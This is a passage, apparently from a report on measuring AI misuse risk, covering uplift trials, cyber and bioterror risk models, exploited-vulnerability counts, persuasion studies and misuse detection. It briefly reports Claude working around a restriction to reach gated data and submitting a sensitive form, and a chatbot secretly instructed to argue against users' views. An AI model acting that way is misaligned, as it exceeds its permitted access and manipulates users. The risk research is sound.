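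Neither difference is reliable. If the four first-attempt successes fell at random, the assisted group would get at least three of them about 26% of the time. The choice between the two outcomes would still matter in a larger study, because the first-attempt result is more relevant to an attacker with scarce materials and the later one to an attacker who can keep trying.

Task difficulty also affects whether a study can detect uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues want tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a control group that mostly succeeds leaves little room to measure uplift. Their own task was too easy by that standard, although staff had helped participants who got stuck. Active Site's core sequence was so hard that few people in either group finished it. Dividing a task into parts that people can attempt separately gives useful data even when they fail some parts,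 and shows where the model helps.

The Los Alamos researchers conclude that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and samples are too small. They prefer detailed records of how people use the model and where they fail. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. Detailed records may be more useful when a study has only ten participants, and they can reveal causes, as the re-examined Active Site notebooks did. But a developer who wants to claim that uplift is small needs an upper bound on it, and a description of a few people's work can't provide one.

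A study's participants should match the threat model. Paid students are a reasonable stand-in for an untrained person with no helpers, but perhaps not for one with years to practise. Participants' skill with AI also matters, and a four-hour course may be too short to teach it.

The control group needs everything that the person in the threat model would have, except the AI being tested. Active Site blocked email and messaging and didn't let participants post on forums, which prevented outside help but also removed options that a real novice would have. Allowing both groups to use those options would have kept the comparison fair and made it more realistic, but Active Site would have had less control over what participants did.

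Longer studies can lower measured uplift, because the unaided group has time to catch up, as at least one person did in Los Alamos. They can also raise it, because the assisted group has time to learn how to use the model. If a report gives results at several points in time, readers can choose the one closest to their threat model.

Researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on during a trial. A trial without them, such as Active Site's, estimates how much the model could help someone who gets past them. A trial of the public product also tests the safeguards, provided the tasks would trigger them. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of assisted participants did not indicate any difficulty overcoming safeguards. However, participants may not have mentioned every refusal, and exam-style questions may prompt fewer refusals than an open request for help with a weapon.

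Safeguards can also change shortly before release. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biological filters off. The variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout.

Even a well-designed trial covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. In its trial, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and had participants do the tasks separately. Hong and colleagues caution that success in the trial wouldn't show that someone could set up a working laboratory or complete the whole process unaided.

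## From added ability to expected harm

Suppose a trial found that a model doubles the share of novices who can complete a laboratory procedure. The risk of an attack might double, or it might hardly change. That depends on how many people would try, how often, what else they would have to get right, who might stop them and how much damage would follow. A threat model is a stated account of these things, and putting numbers on its parts gives a risk estimate:

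expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success at each step, given success at the steps before it × damage per successful attack

Uplift mostly changes the chances of success, though it can also attract new actors or let each one try more often.

### One cyberattack in six parts

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, apply this formula to a cybercrime group that attacks a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The group sends carefully targeted fake emails (spear phishing), gets into the company's systems and installs malware. It then spreads through the network and steals data or money, or collects a ransom. The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, divide the scenario into six parts:

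1. the number of groups that carry out such attacks
2. the number of attempts each group makes in a year
3. the chance that the phishing gets the group in
4. the chance that it then develops and deploys working malware
5. the chance that it then achieves its aims
6. the economic damage from each successful attack

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Fifty groups each make four attempts a year. Their chances of success at the three steps are 20%, 25% and 40%, and each successful attack costs the victim $5 million. The expected result of the 200 attempts is four successes and $20 million of damage a year.

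| Change from the invented baseline | Successful attacks a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $20 million |
| Malware step rises from 25% to 32.5% | 5.2 | $26 million |
| All three steps rise in the same proportion | 8.8 | $44 million |
| Three times as many attempts, with no step any easier | 12 | $60 million |
| Three times as many attempts, and all three steps easier | 26.4 | $132 million |

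If nothing else changes, raising the malware step's chance of success from 25% to 32.5% raises expected harm by 30%. Raising the chances of all three steps by the same proportion makes expected harm about 2.2 times as large (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). A model that made no step easier but let each group launch three times as many attacks would triple expected harm, a larger increase than either.

The effect of a percentage-point gain on expected harm depends on the starting rate. Adding 7.5 points to a step that succeeds 25% of the time raises expected harm by 30%, but adding them to a step that succeeds 5% of the time makes it two and a half times as large. If attackers already succeed at a step 85% of the time, no model can raise expected harm by more than 18% by improving that step alone.

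The condition "given success at the steps before it" also matters, because multiplying success rates measured separately can understate the overall chance of success. Suppose a task has three steps. Half the groups are skilled and succeed at each step 50% of the time, while the other half always fail. The average success rate at each step is 25%, and multiplying the three rates gives 1.6%. But any group that gets past the first step must be skilled, so its chance at each later step is 50%. The true success rate is 25% × 50% × 50%, or about 6%, four times the first answer. A trial that tests each step on different people can't detect this correlation between steps.

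### From a hacking puzzle to a probability

SaferAI's pilot study estimated only the malware step. The researchers wanted to know how a model's score on Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, should change that estimate. They chose five malware-related challenges, which the fastest human teams had solved in between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if this were the hardest challenge their AI model could solve. They told the experts to start from a 25% chance without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

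The experts met online for two hours in two groups. They had 15 minutes per challenge to read about it, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misinterpreted what they were asked. The estimates rose from the 25% baseline to 30–35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. In the invented example, the 40–65% range would put the yearly damage at $32 million to $52 million.

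The experts disagreed more sharply than the range shows. For the hardest challenge, the final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group, and 38% and 38% in the other. The average of 58% is more than ten points away from every expert's estimate. Discussion had narrowed the differences within each group, so the five answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

The high group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. The low group replied that solving an isolated puzzle is different from making malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap". They argue that more capture-the-flag challenges won't close it, and recommend uplift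 studies and research into why experts disagree about a test's validity.

The pilot had other weaknesses. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the challenges came in order of difficulty. They also asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had and whether the model could solve the challenge every time or just once. Experts who assumed different answers to these questions were making estimates for different scenarios.

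The researchers also told the experts to assume that the criminals could use the model's full abilities. The chance of getting past its safeguards is a separate input. If only half the gangs got past them, and the chance of success at the malware step rose to 32.5% for those gangs but stayed at 25% for the rest, the average would be just under 29% and the uplift would be halved.

A model that solves nearly all of Cybench was hypothetical in early 2025. By 2026, in the audit by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of 23 Cybench challenges with no sign of cheating. It would still be a mistake to treat 40–65% as the current chance, because the experts knew only the hardest puzzle their imagined model could solve, and the newest models can also take over whole simulated networks. A network attack involves many connected problems, so this ability addresses part of the low group's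 objection, and an expert from that group might now give a higher figure.

### What no test of a model supplies

Testers can measure some of the chances of success in a threat model, but they can't learn from testing the AI model how many people want to carry out an attack, how often they will try, or how much damage a successful attack would do.

Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* assigns values to these inputs for an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. Where the table gives three values, they are for laboratory biology PhDs, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else.

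| Input | Estimate without the AI help considered | Evidence from testing models |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | None |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | Uplift trials |
| Share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop | Differs by group | Tests of attack planning, in part |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million | None |
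| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | About 20% | None in this scenario |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | None |

The share who would try is especially hard to estimate. Public records show about eight US incidents this century involving the poison ricin, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that the number of people who intend to use it is above ten a year, more than 30 times as high. An error of that size in the epidemic model's estimate of this share would change the final risk estimate by the same factor, regardless of how the AI model scored on a virology test.

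Intent may also depend on ability. Someone who thinks a weapon would take a year and probably fail is less likely to start than someone who expects to succeed in three months. Righetti therefore assumes that when AI makes success more likely, twice as many people in the two less trained groups would try. This doubling is a judgement, and it raises those groups' risk as much as doubling their laboratory skill would.

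The estimated death toll depends on how an analyst treats the largest disasters. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. If the analyst excludes the small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people, the averages fall to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

Together these uncertainties produce very wide ranges. Righetti's central estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic with the AI help is 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1% without the help and 0.6% with it, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%. Their agreement with Righetti is mildly reassuring, though people who review an existing estimate may stay close to it.

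Defences can change the estimated risk by a similar amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

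Cybercrime is far more common than bioterrorism, but data on it is also incomplete. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. So even for ransomware, estimates of the number of attempts and the success rate at each step are partly guesswork.

### What forecasters made of the Active Site trial

The institute's later survey is a rare study of how experts use an uplift result. Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks.

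| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most participants overestimated the novices, and they overestimated the help from AI even more. The superforecasters came closest to the success rates with and without AI, and the virologists were furthest away. The order reverses for uplift, which is the ratio of the two rates. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, and the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The observed ratio was 0.8. Neither pattern proves much about the professions, because the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

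Survey participants also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change compared with the 200-fold range of estimates, which suggests that most of the disagreement was about other inputs. Even the 15 people who had predicted the trial best disagreed widely about the risk. Before the results, their median estimate was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, about a 70-fold difference.

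The answers were much closer together in the follow-up survey. By then, participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so conformity may explain some of the agreement.

Parry and colleagues also asked what people would believe if a similar trial with newer models found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the assisted group succeeding and 5% of the internet group. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. It rose to 1.3% in a scenario where half the novices succeeded.

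A fivefold uplift thus produced only about a twofold rise in estimated risk. One reason may be that novices account for only part of the risk, since the survey's definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, and deliberate attackers might be trained scientists. Suppose novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% and all other causes for 0.2. Multiplying the novices' part by five gives a total of 0.7%, the same as the median answer. Multiplying it by ten, for the case where half of novices succeed, gives 1.2%, close to the median of 1.3%. The participants didn't necessarily reason this way, but the example shows why a developer can't multiply an existing risk estimate by a measured uplift, which applies only to the part of the risk that comes from people like those in the trial.

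Participants did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the assisted group was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasters had just overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, but forecasters in the institute's earlier survey had badly underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists on a written test.

### SaferAI's nine larger models

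After the pilot, SaferAI built complete risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to state agencies stealing secrets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attackers' objectives. It links every input in the risk models to an AI model's performance on Cybench or on BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.

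SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom estimated the inputs for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For each input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the results. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for every input from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The output is a distribution of possible yearly losses.

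This one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. They were lower in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against a large company. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools of the time would hinder or mislead such attackers. Murray and colleagues also suspect a flaw in the method, because the simulated experts' estimates tended to leave out rare, very costly outcomes that the baseline included. If an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $20 million one time in ten, the average is $2.9 million. If the estimate with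 AI leaves out the rare case, the average drops to $1 million, and AI seems to have reduced the damage.

Comparing human and simulated experts on the small-company scenario gives some indication of how far to trust the other scenarios. The simulated experts' estimates of the probability of each step were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. These errors compound when the quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 55% too low, their product is 11 times too small. So despite the close agreement on the steps of an attack, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

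No single input drove the increase across all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver, whereas in the invented example above, tripling the attempts had a larger effect than easing every step. The simulated experts thought attackers would still lack infrastructure and more attacks would draw more police attention. These limits are sensible, but the simulated experts also tended to give low figures for quantities. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra's unaided runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, so skilled labour may now limit the number of attempts less than it did.

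The nine models assume that defenders don't improve and that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, which biases the estimates upward. They also give little weight to extreme losses and exclude entirely new kinds of attack, which biases them downward. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

All nine are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows link causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. An analyst can change one input and recalculate the rest. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds because they can combine information about AI systems with information about the world around them.

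### Whether to put numbers on the risk

SaferAI's argument for numerical risk estimates rests largely on the history of nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic use of probabilities to assess reactor safety. Critics attacked the study, and the commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that the study had written down its assumptions, so reviewers could challenge each one. The study also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with such faults.

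Regulators can also use numbers to set limits. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that a numerical forecast is easier to refute. A company that predicts AI will increase cyber losses tenfold has to revise its model if losses stay level, whereas almost any outcome would fit a prediction that losses will increase "significantly".

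Risk estimates can be checked against what happens for common crimes such as ransomware, but this is much harder for rare catastrophes. An event with a 0.3% chance of happening each year has a 74% chance of not happening in the next century, so nobody will soon learn whether 0.3% was a good estimate.

Numerical estimates can also help people decide what to measure or defend. In the small-company scenario, the experts' estimates implied that attackers without AI fail more often at gaining higher privileges on a system than at moving between machines, and that the reverse is true for attackers using the AI of late 2025. The estimated losses also depended much more on a model's BountyBench score than on its Cybench score, which is a reason for evaluators to prefer tests based on real software. Both findings come from nine people's judgements rather than observed attacks, but other researchers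 can test them.

Critics object that such models make guesses look precise. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter whom SaferAI addresses as Fabien doubts that multiplying many small estimates improves on asking experts directly how much damage they expect. He thinks the multiplication is less useful here than in nuclear safety, because attackers and defenders respond to events. Criminals launch many more attacks when an attack becomes profitable, and companies spend more on defence when their losses mount. In the invented example, tripling the attempts raised damage from $20 million to $60 million. If companies reacted by halving the success rate of phishing, the damage would be $30 million.

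Fabien also thinks that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. An organiser who asks only about the steps and decides alone how to combine them hides that disagreement.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question would lead each expert to imagine a different attack. It cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates, but noted that those results might not apply to its kind of model. It accepted that its assumptions of independent inputs and fixed defences were serious weaknesses. It had not compared the two approaches but hoped to use both, with the broad estimates as a check on the detailed ones.

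The evidence so far partly supports each side. The pilot's experts disagreed widely even about a single step, so asking a narrow question doesn't guarantee agreement. But the study traced the disagreement to what a hacking puzzle reveals about real malware, which is more useful to an evaluator than learning only that the experts disagree about total damage. However, the tenfold gap between human and simulated experts came mainly from quantities, which no benchmark measures, so more careful estimates of each attack step would not have closed it.

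Terrorism researchers have had a similar argument for years. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. Many specialists in that field recommend combining rough numbers with a written account of the threat. A related compromise, which Murray and colleagues attribute to Wisakanto and colleagues, is to place each likelihood in a band spanning about an order of magnitude. This avoids false precision, though two nearly equal estimates can fall in different bands.

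Estimates of the percentage by which AI raises a risk are usually more reliable than estimates of the total risk, because errors in inputs that AI doesn't affect cancel out when an analyst compares the risk with and without AI. If the damage per attack in the invented example were really $50 million instead of $5 million, every total in the table would be ten times too low, but easing the malware step would still raise expected harm by 30%. A developer can therefore reasonably say that a model raises a particular risk by about a third while having little idea how large the risk is.

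Deciding whether the risk is acceptable usually requires an estimate of total expected harm, which is uncertain. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year in his scenario at about $100 billion, which he notes would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' median estimates imply about 6,000 additional deaths, or roughly $50 billion at the same value per death, which falls short of that definition. The choice between these estimates would decide whether the scenario counts as severe, even though the AI's abilities are the same in both and each central estimate of deaths lies well within the other's range of uncertainty.

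## Checking a risk estimate against events after release

Before a release, anyone building a scenario model has to guess how many people will attempt an attack and how often defenders will stop them. Once people are using the AI model, counts can replace some of those guesses. Contact with the real world also shows the effects of a failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, which nobody could have learned from a closed simulation.

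Such records are incomplete, because they contain only the events that somebody noticed and then reported:

recorded events = actual events × share detected × share of detected events reported

Suppose 1,000 frauds take place, and victims notice 300 of them and report 100. If a better detector helped victims notice 600, and they still reported a third of those, the number of recorded frauds would double with no change in the number that took place. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Records also lag behind events, and the worst kinds of event may be too rare to have happened yet.

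### A steady share of twice as many software flaws

Software security has unusually good records. The public CVE catalogue numbers newly published flaws, and other catalogues list the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs by November 13, 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

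The danger can grow even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same. If that share really held at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222.

More direct counts don't yet show a doubling. According to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, and that number held steady while the total number of CVEs rose.

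The two findings are compatible if they cover different periods or different sets of flaws. A list of flaws that became known as exploited in 2026 can include some published years earlier, but the exploited share of flaws published in 2026 would exclude them. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows published and exploited flaws side by side without dividing one by the other. According to the site, caution is needed because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws even if programmers make no more mistakes. The site also cautions that its exploitation count dates each flaw by when a catalogue first listed it, which may be long after the attacks began.

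The 2026 share will eventually be higher than it looks now, because flaws are often listed as exploited well after they are published. In the first half of the year, the median delay was 80 days. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of the year. If that count is comparable with VulnCheck's, about 42% of the flaws published by mid-November had been public for less than 11 weeks. Many of the flaws that attackers will exploit, or already have, were therefore probably not yet on any list.

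Catalogues of exploited flaws can miss some exploitation entirely. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes decoy systems that VulnCheck set up to run OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, from 12 internet addresses. VulnCheck added all eight flaws to its list of exploited flaws, but none were on the list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. An analyst counting exploited flaws in OpenEMR would therefore get eight or zero, depending on the catalogue. Neither count measures how many clinics lost data, because attacks on decoys don't harm patients.

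The records help test one fear, that AI would give attackers many newly discovered flaws to exploit. Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. With so few exploited flaws, the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 2.2%, so attackers could be anywhere from about half to about 1.5 times as likely to exploit an AI-discovered flaw as any other. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity thinks the evidence so far favours defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

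This comparison doesn't cover criminals who use AI to exploit old flaws or write phishing emails. It also counts a flaw once whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand, so it can't measure the number of attacks or their cost.

### Persuasion with and without a willing listener

Experiments on persuasion usually guarantee the persuader an audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants in the main experiments rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after their conversation. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at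 raising donations.

These results are strong evidence of a capability, but the participants had signed up to take part, and the main conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. AI's effect on opinion had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, a median of ten months later.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them finished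 with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Users who met the subject | 60% | All, by design |
| Typical length of the passages naming UBI | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

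The 21 points can't be compared directly with the 12.9 that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, because the 21 is a change in the share of people who support a proposal and the 12.9 is a change in average agreement on a 100-point scale. But the same researchers measured both methods in the table in the same way, and the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the other method.

Lack of exposure explains only part of that gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Someone might have multiplied the effect of an open conversation by that figure, just as researchers weight refusal rates by how often the situation arises. This would have halved the predicted covert effect to 0.18 standard deviations, still more than five times what Velez and colleagues observed.

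The rest of the gap is probably because passing remarks persuade less than sustained arguments, and because the final survey came days or weeks after many of the remarks. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the figure for everyone reached. Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal, because users' own behaviour determined who was in the 24-hour group.

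Their experiment was more realistic than a survey but still artificial. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Ordinary users would probably hear the argument less often. But the researchers also kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, while a determined company could also train a model to persuade.

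Real users can defend themselves in ways that a single session doesn't allow, such as by no longer using the chatbot. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to rate the chatbot as biased, and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder might persuade more people per conversation but lose more customers.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models, so effects as large as those in the studies ought to be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This argument is good against very large effects but much weaker against small ones, because an ordinary opinion poll, with a margin of error of about three points, could easily miss a one-point shift. Among ten million users, one point would be 100,000 people. Velez and colleagues' interval allows for anything from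 no shift in the intended direction to a shift of 370,000 people.

### What an average crash rate leaves out

A driverless-car company knows how many miles its cars have covered, so it can calculate their crash rate per mile. Imagine a company whose cars have driven 200 million miles with 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. One night several of the cars drive into a construction closure on a freeway. Nobody is hurt, but the regulator bars the cars from freeways.

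The incident doesn't contradict the 80% reduction, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injury crashes. Even if closures did cause crashes, the average might hardly change. If the cars drove one mile in 100,000 through a closure and crashed there at 1,000 times the average human rate, those crashes would add 1% of the human rate to the company's overall rate, making the reduction 79% instead of 80%. The average is the right figure for judging whether a typical trip is safer than with a human driver, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars on freeways also needs to know how they behave around road crews.

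The average also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, but cars that run the same software may all misread the same scene, so a fleet with a low yearly crash rate could still have many crashes in one night.

Even 200 million miles is a small sample for the worst outcomes. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average two over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would still have about a 14% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, so a clean record would be some evidence that the fleet is safer, but not proof.

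The ban would also change the cars' exposure, because they would drive only on other roads. If the company's crash rate changed the following year, the cause could be the different mix of roads rather than better or worse driving.

### Counting misuse in live traffic

AI developers can search their own traffic for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment includes whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, its priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

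For Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, not the share of all misuse that Anthropic catches, because misuse that neither classifier flags is left out of the calculation. Anthropic's earlier paper *Clio* (2024) had a similar limitation because it treated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings of conversations for signs of concerning behaviour as "ground truth" for judging the company's safety classifiers. Human reviewers, or test conversations planted by staff, would give a more independent check.

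Even a false-positive rate of 1% makes the total number of flags hard to interpret. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is potentially harmful by the stronger classifier's standard. In a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 10,000 of the others, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. (Reviewers can do much better than that by starting with the high-priority flags.) An analyst can correct for the errors:

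harmful share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, the formula returns the 1,000 harmful conversations. But if the analyst assumed a false-positive rate of 0.95%, the same flags would imply about 1,650, and at 1.05% they would imply about 350. When misuse is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can cause a large error in the estimate.

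Even a correct flag does not show that harm occurred. Claude may have refused the request. If it answered, the answer may have been wrong or no better than what the user could find elsewhere, and the user may never have acted on it. A rise in flags after June might also partly reflect better detection, since Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

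Detectors can find misuse only in the traffic they examine. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access. The lack of blocked requests in those 133 million exchanges is therefore not evidence that nobody asked for such help. Misuse is also harder to detect among customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't keep, because it may become apparent only across many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool, released for public testing in November, that looks for such patterns while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

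Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. The cases prove that certain kinds of misuse happen and show how the perpetrators worked. The report says that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity the company found, so readers can't use them to calculate how often misuse happens.

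### Revising the earlier estimate

Events after release can test a risk estimate only if the estimate predicts something observable. A developer could write that it expects fewer than five serious attacks a year involving the model and expects to detect half of them, which is easier to check than "the risk is low." The developer should define "serious attack" in advance, because it may be tempted to narrow the definition after one occurs.

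A year without a detected attack is evidence for a lower attack rate, but the strength of that evidence depends on what share of attacks investigators detect. Suppose an analyst considers true rates of 0.5 and five attacks a year equally likely, and investigators detect half of all attacks. The chance of detecting none in a year is then 78% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one. After such a year, by Bayes' rule, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.08), or about 90%.

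| Rates that the analyst thinks equally likely | Share of events detected | Probability of the lower rate after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 5 attacks a year | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 or 5 attacks a year | 5% | 56% |
| 0.3% or 3% yearly chance of a catastrophe | 100% | 51% |

If detection is poor, a year without reported incidents should change a risk estimate only slightly. For catastrophes, it should change the estimate hardly at all, even if one would certainly be noticed, because a year without a catastrophe was very likely at both the higher and the lower rate being compared. Evidence about rare catastrophes therefore has to come from their precursors, such as attempts, near misses and failed safeguards.

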